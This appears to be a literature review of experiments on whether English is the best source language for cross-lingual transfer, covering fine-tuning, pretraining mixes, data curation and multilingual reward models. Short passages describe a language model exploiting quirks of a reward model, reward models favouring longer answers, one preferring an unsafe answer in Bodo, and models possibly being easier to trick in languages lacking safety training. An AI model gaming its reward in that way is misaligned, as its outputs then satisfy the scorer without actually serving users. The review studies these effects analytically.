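The one hint of a safety problem comes from Schut and colleagues, who noticed that vulgar words appeared in the middle layers more often in some languages than in others, particularly those in which developers had not done safety training. They suggest that such models might be easier to trick into harmful answers, and that safety training may need to cover each language separately. But the vulgar words didn't necessarily reach the output, and the researchers didn't test whether the models were easier to trick. To show that the leaning toward English itself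 does harm, someone would have to weaken it in a model, change nothing else, and find that speakers of other languages got better answers.

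## Controlled experiments: whether English is the best language to train on

The most direct way to test the value of English as a training language is to train the same model on the same material in different languages and compare the results. Researchers were slow to do this. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most studies simply trained on English. Two popular benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE, had dropped the training data that was available in other languages for some of their tasks.

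Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether English is the best language to train on. Some changed the language of the labelled examples, some the language of the pretraining text, and some only the language of a few examples in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on one language at a time

Turc and colleagues used two Google models, mBERT and mT5, already trained on plain text in more than 100 languages. They fine-tuned each copy of a model on labelled examples in one source language, then tested it in many target languages. Both models are tiny by today's standards, and each copy could do only the task it was fine-tuned for. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer studies use the same method and share some of its problems.

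Some target languages are harder for a model than others, whatever it trains on. To allow for this, the researchers measured relative zero-shot ability:

Z(S→T) = (score in T after training on S) ÷ (score in T after training on T)

Suppose a model gets 80% of Turkish questions right after training on Turkish, 74% after training on German and 72% after training on English. Then Z(German→Turkish) is 74 ÷ 80 = 0.925 and Z(English→Turkish) is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90. The researchers multiplied these values by 100, so German would score 2.5 points higher than English. Each source language's overall score is its average across all the target languages.

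There were three main tasks. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In PAWS-X, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in XQuAD it finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. Three tasks and two models make six settings, and another language beat English in five of them. These are some of the XNLI averages, with the other languages shown as points above or below English:

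| Source language | mBERT | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| English (average Z × 100) | 91.3 | 95.6 |
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Turkish | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Thai | −9.4 | +0.5 |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 |

German and Russian were better source languages than English for both mBERT and mT5. When the target was Turkish, training on German beat training on English by 2.3 points with mBERT and 2.6 with mT5. Most other source languages did much better with one model than with the other. Thai was one of the worst sources for mBERT but slightly better than English for mT5. On PAWS-X, Japanese trailed English by 5.4 points with mBERT but led it by 1.5 with mT5. Grammar can't fully explain how well a language works as a source, because Thai and Japanese grammar were the same for both models. Turc and colleagues suspected that mT5's more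 comprehensive pretraining had narrowed the gaps.

### The translation confound

The German training data was machine-translated from the English original. Translation usually loses some meaning, so it is surprising that the German version worked better. Using translated data also makes the languages hard to compare, because translation quality varies between them. Urdu may have done badly because the system translated poorly into Urdu, which could explain why German beat Urdu but not why German beat the original English.

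Machine translation might explain the advantage over English, because it adds a little noise, which can stop a model from memorising quirks of its training data. To test this, Turc and colleagues trained models on human translations of the much smaller XNLI test set and on machine translations of the same sentences. German beat English by 1.2 points with the human translation and by 0.6 with the machine translation. Spanish beat it by 1.5 and 1.4. The advantage therefore did not depend on machine translation.

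The result may still have depended on translation, because the training and test data were translated in every language except English. A model trained on translated German may get used to the features of translated text, which would help it on a test in translated Turkish. This would put English at a disadvantage against every other source language, and using human translations would not remove the problem.

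A further experiment on question answering came closer to a fair comparison because the English data was also translated. The researchers took questions that people had originally written in Finnish, translated them by machine into English, German and Russian, and tested the models on questions written in each target language. With mT5, training on English scored 4.8 points higher than training on German, 10.2 higher than Russian, and 2.1 higher than the original Finnish. But question answering with mT5 was also the only setting where English had won in the main experiment, so this result doesn't show whether German would still lead on XNLI if the English data there were also translated.

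English's advantage in that setting may have had other causes. Some answers in XQuAD are English names. In the Greek version, 9.4% of the answers were in Latin letters (such as "Lady Gaga"), and Greek scores fell the most when the researchers trained on German or Russian instead of English. The pretraining mix may also have contributed. When Turc and colleagues pretrained a new version of mT5 with equal shares of every language, training on German scored 0.5 points higher than training on English, and training on Russian scored 1.6 points higher. However, the new version was pretrained on only 32 billion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for the original, so the shorter pretraining could also explain the change.

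### Newer models and examples in the prompt

*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) tested how well models trained in one language could label the role of each sentence in research papers in another. English and Japanese were strong source languages for all four models, one based on mBERT and three larger language models, while French and Russian were among the weakest. A source language tended to transfer better if the model also did well on that language's own test. Transfer could work much better in one direction than in the other. A small Qwen model scored 0.642 in Chinese after training on Japanese, but only 0.451 in Japanese after training on Chinese.

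People now often skip fine-tuning and put a few worked examples in the prompt instead. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the language of four such examples, keeping the content the same, across seven tasks and six small models. Examples in the target language worked best in only about 24% of cases, and English examples worked worst in about 16%. Each task covered between 7 and 18 languages, so if the choice made no difference, any one language would come last roughly a tenth of the time. English came last more often than that, but it was far from the worst choice in general.

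Philippy and colleagues also report that the languages in which models perform best make the weakest sources, with a correlation of −0.93. This may largely result from their scoring method, which gave each source its average result on all the *other* languages. Suppose a model always scores 90 in English, 70 in German and 50 in Swahili, whatever the language of the examples. English then scores 60 as a source (the average of 70 and 50), while Swahili scores 80 (the average of 90 and 70). Swahili looks like a much better source, although the language of the examples made no difference. The correlation in this case would be exactly −1. The finding that low-resource languages make the best sources may have the same flaw. Counting how often each source comes first or last for a given target avoids this problem.

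### Pretraining on equal amounts of text

Before these experiments, all of the models had been trained on more English than any other language, or at least on far more English than most other languages. Malkin, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2022), in *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer*, removed English's advantage by using 10 million characters of Wikipedia in each of 22 languages. The full English Wikipedia had about 14.4 billion characters, roughly a thousand times as many as the Wikipedia in Piedmontese, a language of northern Italy.

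In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on each pair of languages and tested how well it could fill in hidden words. They then compared its score in each language with that of a model trained on that language alone. Japanese, Telugu, Finnish and Russian were among the languages that helped others most, while English helped relatively little. Often only one language in a pair benefited. Adding Finnish raised the German score by 51%, but adding German lowered the Finnish score by 24%.

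The researchers then tested whether helpful languages also improved transfer on labelled tasks. They pretrained models on the same six test languages plus four others. When the other four were Japanese, Telugu, Finnish and Russian, the average zero-shot score was 28.1 for labelling parts of speech and 15.6 for recognising names. When they were English, Nepali, Burmese and Armenian, the scores were 26.9 and 14.8. The differences are small, and English, included partly because it is a popular source, was only one of four languages in the weaker group. A model trained on the same amount of text from the six test languages alone scored 27.4 and 15.6, so even the most helpful languages added little.

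Equal numbers of characters also don't guarantee equal content. Each character carries more meaning in Japanese and Chinese than in English, which may have made Japanese look like a better training language than it is, though this can't explain the results for Finnish or Russian. And 10 million characters is only about 20 novels' worth of text. The study is reasonable evidence that English text isn't especially useful for teaching a small model other languages, but much weaker evidence about models trained on trillions of words.

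Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, worked at a much larger scale, with 774 training runs. To compare source languages, they used models with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recorded how well it predicted text. Then they trained a second model on a half-and-half mixture of the source and target languages, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the target language equally well. The bilingual transfer score is

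score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs ÷ 42 billion)

If the source language neither helps nor harms, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5, because source-language text has replaced some of the target-language text. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, because the source language has hindered learning of the target language.

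English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). But a source could often rank this high just by doing less harm than the others. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, and a negative score indicates harm. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 24 of the languages and found that English had the highest average, at −0.005, followed by Hebrew at −0.074. Adding English therefore made almost no difference, on average, to how much target-language text a model needed. The harm may be smaller in today's largest models, because Longpre and colleagues found that interference between languages shrank as models grew.

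Most of these scores are estimates. The main text of *ATLAS* reports direct measurements for 80 language pairs, though an appendix gives the number as 90. For the rest, the researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time and used the effects on other languages to predict the score. The predictions explained about 85% of the variation among the measured pairs. However, English made up 5% of the model's original training text, and no other language made up more than about 1.4%, which may have affected the estimates for English.

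Training on the same number of tokens in each language doesn't mean training on the same amount of distinct text. The collection used in *ATLAS* has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 7.9 billion of Hindi. To train on 42 billion tokens of Hindi, a model has to go through the same text more than five times, and it learns less from each repetition, while the same amount of English requires no repetition. Part of English's high ranking may therefore be due to its larger supply of text.

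Harmsen and colleagues tried to estimate how much such differences matter. They adjusted the scores for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, whether the two languages share a script, how closely related they are, and how near each other they are spoken. After the adjustment, Marathi and Filipino ranked highest instead of English. The top language varied when they repeated the analysis, but English consistently fell in the ranking.

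The adjusted score shows that Marathi helped more than the researchers' model would predict from its resources and its similarity to other languages. That doesn't mean developers should train on Marathi instead of English, because there is far less Marathi text. The analysis also left out some strong source languages, including Spanish and German, and the adjustment can't establish what caused the original ranking. Still, the result is consistent with Malkin and colleagues' finding that English looks much less special once researchers allow for the amount of data.

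### Improving the English text

Another approach is to keep the languages and the amount of text in each the same and vary only the quality of the text. Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, pairing English with each of 13 other languages. They work at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in finding that curation works. Each model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in the other language.

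Improving only the English half raised scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, with Bengali the exception. The average relative gain across all 13 was 3.91%, which would lift a score of 40 to about 41.6. Languages more like English tended to gain more, with gains of 8.56% for languages such as Spanish, French and German and 3.94% for languages such as Hindi and Arabic. Improving the other half as well, with methods adapted to each language, raised the average gain to 16.87%. Better text in the other language also raised English scores by an average of 1.21%.

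This is good evidence that the quality of English text affects how well a model learns other languages. But a developer who wants a better Hindi model will gain more by improving the Hindi text too. Besides removing bad pages, the company chose which documents to keep and added text that a language model had rewritten, so the experiment can't show how much simple cleaning would achieve.

The tests may also have favoured English material. They included multilingual versions of MMLU and ARC (a school science test), both originally written in English. Takase and Honda's Japanese results suggest that gains on translated questions may not extend to local knowledge. A model may well learn science from better English pages and use it in Hindi, but it is less likely to learn about Indian tenancy law from them.

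Carranza and colleagues also added English documents translated into Hindi, Bengali and Arabic to the training text. Translating randomly chosen documents helped only slightly, but translating documents that an automatic filter had rated highly gave an average relative gain of 5.09%. Curation designed for each language worked better still. If developers find good pages easier to identify in English than in Bengali, a translated English page may be more useful to a model than a typical Bengali one, but that advantage would come from the English web rather than the English language.

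### African languages as targets

English does especially badly as a source language for some African languages. Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022) built *MasakhaNER 2.0*, a dataset of news in 20 African languages in which native speakers marked dates and the names of people, organisations and places. They tested how well systems trained on one language could find these names and dates in another. Using the best source language for each target instead of English raised the score by an average of 14 F1 points. On XNLI, by comparison, the best alternatives to English had gained only two or three points.

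Some of the difference comes from the languages themselves. In isiZulu, isiXhosa and chiShona, the capital letter in a name often follows a prefix, as it does in the word "isiZulu". A system trained on English may rely on finding capitals at the start of words. Source languages also tended to work better if they were spoken near the target language's home region, or if their training data mentioned the same people and places. A system that has learned from Hausa news may recognise a Nigerian politician's name in Yoruba because it has seen the name before. English-language news from Nigeria might provide some of the same benefit.

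The figure of 14 points also applies only if the developer knows which source is best. Adelani and colleagues could identify it by testing every source on labelled data in the target language, which a developer using zero-shot transfer doesn't have.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, looked for a way to choose a source language in advance. They ran 816 transfer experiments with 12 African languages and three models, and compared several predictors of transfer. One of the best was the "cosine gap", which is how much more similar a model's vectors are for a sentence and its translation than for randomly paired sentences from the two languages. A large gap suggests that the model represents the same meaning similarly in both languages.

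The cosine gap had an average correlation of 0.41 with transfer scores, which makes it useful but unreliable. For recognising names and labelling parts of speech, it predicted transfer about as well as a measure of how closely related the languages are. It predicted transfer poorly for classifying the sentiment of tweets, probably because the researchers had calculated it on more formal text.

They also found that pooling results from different models can reverse the conclusion. For recognising names, a larger gap went with better transfer within each of the three models, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.60. When they pooled the results, the correlation became −0.18. AfriBERTa had the largest gaps on average and the lowest scores, and this difference between models hid the pattern within each one. A developer therefore can't assume that the best source for one model will be the best for another.

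How well English works as a source language for transfer depends partly on the other text used to train the model. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani (2022) continued pretraining an existing multilingual model on text in 17 African languages. Including English, French and Arabic text at this stage improved later transfer from those three languages to the African ones.

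### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment managed to equalise. No experiment removed every advantage or disadvantage of English:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they kept equal | What could still affect the result for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turc and colleagues | Language of the labelled examples | Content of the examples | More English in pretraining could help it; being the only untranslated source could hurt it |
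| Malkin and colleagues | Languages of the pretraining text | Characters of Wikipedia text | Some other scripts pack more content into each character |
| Longpre and colleagues | Languages of the pretraining text | Number of tokens | English has enough text to avoid repetition |
| Carranza and colleagues | Quality of the text | Amount of text in each language | Tests that began in English could make English text look more useful |
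| Adelani and colleagues | Language of the labelled examples | Test in each target language | English examples may mention different people and places |

The most likely explanation is that English is useful for pretraining mainly because there is so much English text and some of it is very good. English ranked highly in *ATLAS*, where it had far more distinct text than most languages, but not in Malkin and colleagues' experiment, which used equal amounts of Wikipedia text for each language. Improving the quality of the English text also made it more useful. However, Malkin and colleagues' models were so small that it is uncertain whether English would still rank low in a balanced experiment with a modern model.

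English has an advantage in fine-tuning because most models are already best at it after pretraining, but German and Russian matched or beat it in most of Turc and colleagues' tests. The training method may matter as much as the language. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that models with strong mathematical reasoning in English did not reliably do well in other languages. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally transferred their skills better than those trained to imitate worked answers, particularly to Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. But these were existing models that also differed in their starting points and training data, so the training method may not be the cause.

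The best source language also depends on whom the developer wants to serve. If a system has to work in dozens of languages, English is a reasonable default, and switching to German might gain or lose a few points. If the developer knows the target is isiZulu, labels in a nearby African language could help far more than English ones.

None of these experiments trained a reward model, and most used tasks whose answers stay the same after translation. If two sentences contradict each other in English, good Turkish translations of them will too. Preferences may not carry over as reliably, so the best source language for these tasks may not be the best one for preference data.

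## Reward model experiments: English preferences used to align other languages

Wu and colleagues directly tested whether preferences transfer between languages by training reward models on human judgements in one language and using them to steer language models that write in another. This generally worked, and English was often the best source. They could only guess why English worked so well, but their published results can be used to partly test that guess.

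### Swapping reward models between languages

One task was summarising texts in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, with reward models trained on Seahorse, a collection of summaries that people had rated individually. The other was open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, using preferences from OpenAssistant volunteers. The language models, small versions of Google's mT5 and PaLM 2, had already been fine-tuned on examples in the target language, so only the reward model came from a different language.

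The researchers steered the models with best-of-n, picking from 64 answers, and with reinforcement learning. Judges compared each steered model with the same model before steering. The win rate is how often they preferred the steered version, so 50% means no improvement. Human judges, who described themselves as native or advanced speakers, rated only English and Spanish output. Reinforcement learning barely worked on the dialogue data, so human judges rated only the best-of-n output for that data.

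| Language of the reward model | English summaries, best-of-n | Spanish summaries, best-of-n | English summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish summaries, reinforcement learning | English dialogue, best-of-n | Spanish dialogue, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 64.2% | – | – |
| English | 60.9% | 67.4% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 69.0% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
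| Russian | 51.9% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 60.6% | – | – |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 66.3% | 63.3% | 64.9% | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 64.7% | – | – |

All 22 foreign pairings scored above 50%, though three only barely did. The foreign reward model did better than the native one in 12 of the 22. For example, people preferred the steered English dialogue 71.4% of the time with a Spanish reward model and 67.6% with an English one. A single difference this small means little, because each best-of-n figure comes from 100 comparisons and could easily be off by nearly ten points. The reinforcement learning figures come from 250 comparisons and could be off by about six.

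The Spanish reward model scores highest in four of the table's six columns, and the English model in only one. The claim that English is usually the best source is based on automated judges' ratings. When a larger PaLM 2 model judged the best-of-n results, English was the best source for all six summarisation targets and all three dialogue targets. GPT-4 ranked English first for seven of those nine. But when GPT-4 judged summaries from reinforcement learning, Vietnamese was the best source for five of the six targets. The best source depended on both the steering method and the judge.

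Using a reward model from another language also doesn't remove the need for examples in the target language. With Turkish demonstrations, the English reward model had a win rate of 67.2% on Turkish summaries under best-of-n. With demonstrations machine-translated from English, the rate fell to 47.1%, worse than not using the reward model. Most of the drop probably came from differences in the kind of text rather than from translation, because translating the Turkish demonstrations into English and back lowered the rate only to 61.7%. Under reinforcement learning, the rate didn't fall. It was 54.8% with the Turkish demonstrations and 59.6% with the translated ones. Best-of-n depends more on the demonstrations because it can only choose among answers the model already writes.

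### Why a foreign reward model can beat a native one

Wu and colleagues suggest that a native reward model has quirks that a language model can exploit. Suppose the summaries Turkish raters liked happened to contain the word *ayrıca* ("moreover") unusually often. A Turkish reward model might learn to reward the word itself, and a language model steered by it would then overuse *ayrıca*. A German reward model may similarly favor a German word, but a model writing in Turkish will almost never produce that word.

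To look for such quirks, the researchers tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone, ignoring word order. The predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. The difference is in the expected direction but small. A reward model also recognizes more words in its own language, so its scores may depend on them for good reason.

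If the account is right, native reward models should do especially badly under reinforcement learning, which gives the language model more opportunity to exploit quirks than best-of-n does. The human ratings of summaries fit this prediction, with foreign reward models beating native ones in eight of ten cases under reinforcement learning and three of ten under best-of-n. GPT-4's ratings do not fit it, because foreign reward models won in 13 of 30 cases under reinforcement learning and 16 of 30 under best-of-n. Wu and colleagues also found no clear link between how far training had moved a model and its win rate, so they saw no sign of the exploitation their account relies on.

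Even if native reward models have exploitable quirks, that would explain why a foreign reward model can outperform a native one, but not why English should be the best foreign language to use.

### Testing the two suggested causes

The paper suggests in a single sentence that English was most often the best source "perhaps due to the relatively higher annotator quantity and quality" or "implicit modeling assumptions". It cites Yu and colleagues for the first cause and Dyer and colleagues for the second, but neither group had studied reward models. Yu and colleagues used unscreened crowdworkers in their pilot, and Dyer and colleagues studied a parsing algorithm.

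The data give little evidence that the English annotators were better. Two people rating the same Seahorse summaries agreed 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish. Better annotators should also produce labels that are easier to learn, but the English reward model correctly predicted 67.4% of new English ratings, while the Turkish one correctly predicted 73.2% of new Turkish ratings. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the share of good summaries differed between languages. Accuracy also did not predict how useful a reward model was. The Vietnamese one was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common rating, yet it did best when used for reinforcement learning.

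English did have more data. Its summarisation reward model learned from 14,031 ratings, while the others had between 7,679 and 8,741. For dialogue, English had 22,076 comparisons, Spanish 13,714 and Russian 2,627. Wu and colleagues report that the amount of data did not match the ranking of source languages. That is true of the exact order, but the two are fairly close under best-of-n. Averaging each source's published win rates over all six summarisation targets gives these orders:

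- **By PaLM 2's ratings:** English, German, Turkish, Spanish, Vietnamese, Russian
- **By number of ratings in the training data:** English, Spanish, German, Turkish, Vietnamese, Russian

The rank correlation is 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders. With GPT-4's ratings, it is 0.60 for best-of-n but only 0.09 for reinforcement learning. Six languages are too few for a firm conclusion, and the five besides English had such similar amounts of data that their order may be due to chance. But English had 60% more data, which could have contributed to its lead. Retraining the English reward model on about 8,000 ratings would help check this, but the paper reports no such test.

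Another comparison in the paper is evidence against the idea that English led because it had better annotators or more data. The researchers machine-translated each set of ratings into each target language and trained a new reward model on the translation, which changed the language of the text but not the labels or their number. If the labels explained English's lead, the English ratings should have kept it after translation.

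English ratings mostly lost their advantage over ratings from other languages when they were translated before reward model training. Reward models trained on the original English ratings had an average best-of-n win rate of 64.7% across the five non-English target languages, compared with 58.7% for those trained on translations. For the other five source languages, translation lowered the average by only about 0.4 points. English was the best foreign source for all five targets before translation, but for only one afterwards. This suggests that something about training on English text gave the advantage, though the evidence comes from one task and one automated judge, and translation may have damaged the English data more than the rest.

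English text could have an advantage because of the model's design or because of the large amount of English in its pretraining data. But the amount of pretraining text did not predict how the source languages ranked. Russian was the second most common of the six languages in mT5's pretraining data, yet it was the weakest source under best-of-n when PaLM 2 rated the outputs.

The researchers checked 123 grammatical and sound features and found little evidence that transfer worked better between languages that shared them. Only four features were statistically significant, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. This analysis tested whether similarity between the source and target languages mattered, but it did not test whether the model's design suited languages like English. Turkish is a better test of that, because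 its word order and word structure are so different from those of English. It was a slightly better source than English in GPT-4's average best-of-n ratings, which is hard to explain if the design strongly favours English grammar. A tokeniser or some other part of the system could still favour English in ways these tests would not detect.

### English originals against translations

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs, many of them labelled by other models, into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, keeping the labels and the amount of data constant. They also translated the test, RewardBench, from English. It checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

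The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the English-trained reward model was than the one trained on the test language. The last column comes from results in the appendix.

| Test | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, average | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Italian, average | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Korean, average | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
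| Chinese, average | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Chinese, ordinary chat only | −14.0 | −11.1 | −12.9 |

With the smaller models, English led in every language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. Since the labels were the same in every version, better English annotators can't explain the lead.

In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model had the higher average score, but on ordinary chat it was right only 54.7% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Its lead came from the reasoning category (mathematics and programming), where it was 26.7 points ahead. Without that category, the Chinese-trained model would have led by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen. A developer who looked only at the average could choose the reward model that is worse at judging everyday Chinese conversation.

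English may have led because it was the only training language whose text had not gone through a translation system. Translation can spoil a preference pair by smoothing over the difference between the two answers, or by garbling computer code, which might help explain the large gap in reasoning. Wu and colleagues' results dropped when they translated the English ratings, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Turc and colleagues found that training data translated from English into German could beat the English original on a simpler task, so translation isn't always harmful.

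The test may also have favoured English. Its questions and correct answers both came from English, so it could not show where Chinese speakers would prefer a different answer.

The English-trained reward model's lead nearly disappeared with the larger Qwen model, where the Spanish-trained one beat it on the Spanish, Italian and Chinese tests. Better models may be less affected by flawed translations, or may depend less on English in general. Either way, results from 3-billion-parameter models are weak grounds for choosing English for the much larger models in use today.

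Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to align a language model. They had Qwen 2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and trained it to favour the answer with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The English reward model raised the win rate most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. It tied with the native reward model in Chinese and did better in the other three languages.

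### Whether English disturbs the model least

Hong and colleagues think English preference data works well because training on it changes the model's internal representations least. In their view, training on preferences in other languages damages more of the useful knowledge the model gained from multilingual pretraining.

To measure this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and recorded the vector it produced for each version. Stacking the five vectors gives a matrix, which has five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅. These describe how much the vectors extend in each of five independent directions, with the largest first. The measure is the share belonging to the largest:

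f = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

A higher *f* means that the model represents the languages more alike. It is 1 if all five vectors point the same way, and 0.2 if they have equal lengths and are all at right angles. With only two languages and vectors of equal length, *f* would be 0.5 at right angles, 0.63 at 60 degrees and 0.79 at 30 degrees.

The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model on this measure. The Korean-trained ones moved furthest, towards representing all five languages the same way. The changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama's non-English reward models were also less accurate than Qwen's.

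This change may not be harmful. Under Idris and colleagues' cosine gap, for example, similar vectors for translated sentences are a good sign, provided that the vectors for unrelated sentences are less similar. Hong and colleagues compared only versions of the same passage, so their measure would rise whether the model had become better at recognising shared meaning or had started to represent every passage the same way. Comparing unrelated passages as well would distinguish the two.

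The translation problem also applies here. Korean is probably harder than Spanish to translate from English, so clumsy Korean text may have affected the model more than the Korean language itself did. The account is still plausible, and it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that English ratings became much less useful when translated. But the evidence comes from only a few reward models, all trained on versions of the same English data.

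### Preferences collected in other languages

Much of the later work still starts from English. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, an English collection labelled by GPT-4, and had a newer OpenAI model translate them. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) translated 3,000 prompts from the same collection. Such studies can test training methods but can't show whether judgements by Turkish speakers would work better.

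The HelpSteer3-Preference data allows a comparison without translated preferences. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts and another on the multilingual part, both starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They tested both models in English. The model trained without English preferences was more accurate on RM-Bench (82.4% compared with 79.9%) but less accurate on JudgeBench (69.4% compared with 73.7%).

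The two reward models differed most in how they treated long answers. When a correct answer and a wrong one were both short, each model chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the researchers made only the wrong answer longer, the English-trained model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the other's to 78.3%.

Reward models trained on data in one language may succeed in others partly because of a crude preference for longer answers that happens to hold in several languages. A model doesn't need to understand Turkish to detect which of two Turkish answers is longer. In Wu and colleagues' dialogue data, a rule based only on length matched people's choices 66% to 71% of the time, about as often as the reward models did. The reward models also agreed with this rule more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

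When Wang and colleagues used their reward models to align a language model, the English-trained reward model did much better. It raised the language model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other reward model raised it to 69.8. Language models grade tests of this kind and often favour longer answers, so the English-trained reward model may have benefited from a similar bias. It also had four times as much training data, and the two sets of data differed in their annotators and prompts. All the tests were in English, so we can't tell from them which reward model would serve speakers of the other 13 languages better.

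In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested models in other languages. They asked native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese to rate answers to questions about their own and other cultures, including social norms, proverbs and everyday habits. They trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the best and worst answers, without a separate reward model, and trained other copies on translations of two English preference collections. GPT-4o graded the results against human reference answers, and its grades had a 0.93 correlation with native speakers' grades.

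Training on native cultural preferences gave better results than training on translated data in 19 of 20 comparisons, although the translated datasets were larger, by as much as 17 times in Japanese. Llama 3.1's Chinese score, for example, was 3.78 out of 10 before either kind of training, 4.16 after training on translated UltraFeedback data, and 4.89 after training on the native preferences.

The subject of the questions may explain more of this than the language. The native data was about culture, like the test, while the translated data was about general helpfulness. The researchers also tried the Chinese comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference, which are native but not about culture. For three of the four models, these comparisons gave lower scores than translated UltraFeedback and left the model worse at cultural questions than before. Native speakers' judgements seem to help most when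 they are about things that differ between cultures.

Transfer from English also varies by subject. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports tests of English-trained reward models on posts from three Reddit forums, translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. On a forum for simple explanations, training on English preferences raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points over the untrained model, to between 63% and 68%. On a forum for legal advice, it raised accuracy by only 1 to 6 points, to between 60% and 63%. The posts and votes came from an English-language site, so this doesn't test knowledge of another country's law. An English-trained reward model would probably help the tenant in Izmir even less.

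### Low-resource languages

Wu and colleagues tested summarisation in six languages that all have plenty of digital text, and they warned that results might differ for languages with less. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two openly available reward models in the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The researchers translated three English preference datasets into each language and corrected the translations by hand.

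The reward models did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 52.7% across the 24 combinations of language, dataset and model, and a range of 43.8% to 62.5%. In one example, a user asked how to hotwire a car. The reward model scored the safe answer higher than the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one), so best-of-n would have shown a Bodo speaker the unsafe answer.

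Transfer depends on how well the reward model handles the target language, and these two had probably been trained on very little Bodo or Santali. Ghosal and colleagues got better results by giving the reward model rated examples from better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, before it scored an answer. With examples chosen by their method, the larger model's accuracy on the Santali safety data rose from 43.8% to 67.9%, but it still chose the unsafe answer about a third of the time. The study didn't compare reward models trained on different source languages, so its results don't show whether English was a worse source than Hindi would have been.

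### Rewards that need no annotators

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic and mathematics puzzles in 11 languages, one language at a time. A program, rather than human annotators, checked each answer, so the quality of the judgements was the same in every language. In the main comparison, they also rewarded the models for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the puzzle.

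English was often not the best language to train on. Training on English puzzles raised scores on Korean ones by an average of 23.5 points, but training on Russian or Japanese raised them by 26.3. For Telugu, the gain was 18.9 points from English and 23.1 from Bengali. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports a larger gap in a smaller study of reinforcement learning, with average scores of 71.5% after training on German and 62.7% after training on English. Other languages did not show this advantage over English when the study used supervised fine-tuning.

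These results suggest that English has no general advantage when the rewards are equally reliable in every language. But Dobler and colleagues found one clear benefit of English. Some of the models could already solve difficult mathematics problems, and training them on easier puzzles in other languages often damaged this ability, while training on English puzzles mostly avoided the damage. For one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, scores on difficult problems fell by about 16 points in the training language and 21 points in other languages, averaged over all 11 training languages.

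This gives some support to Hong and colleagues' idea that English disturbs a model least. The models had probably learned much of their advanced mathematics in English, so English puzzles may have kept those skills in use. But checking a puzzle's answer is very different from judging whether advice is polite or useful, and the study did not include reward models.

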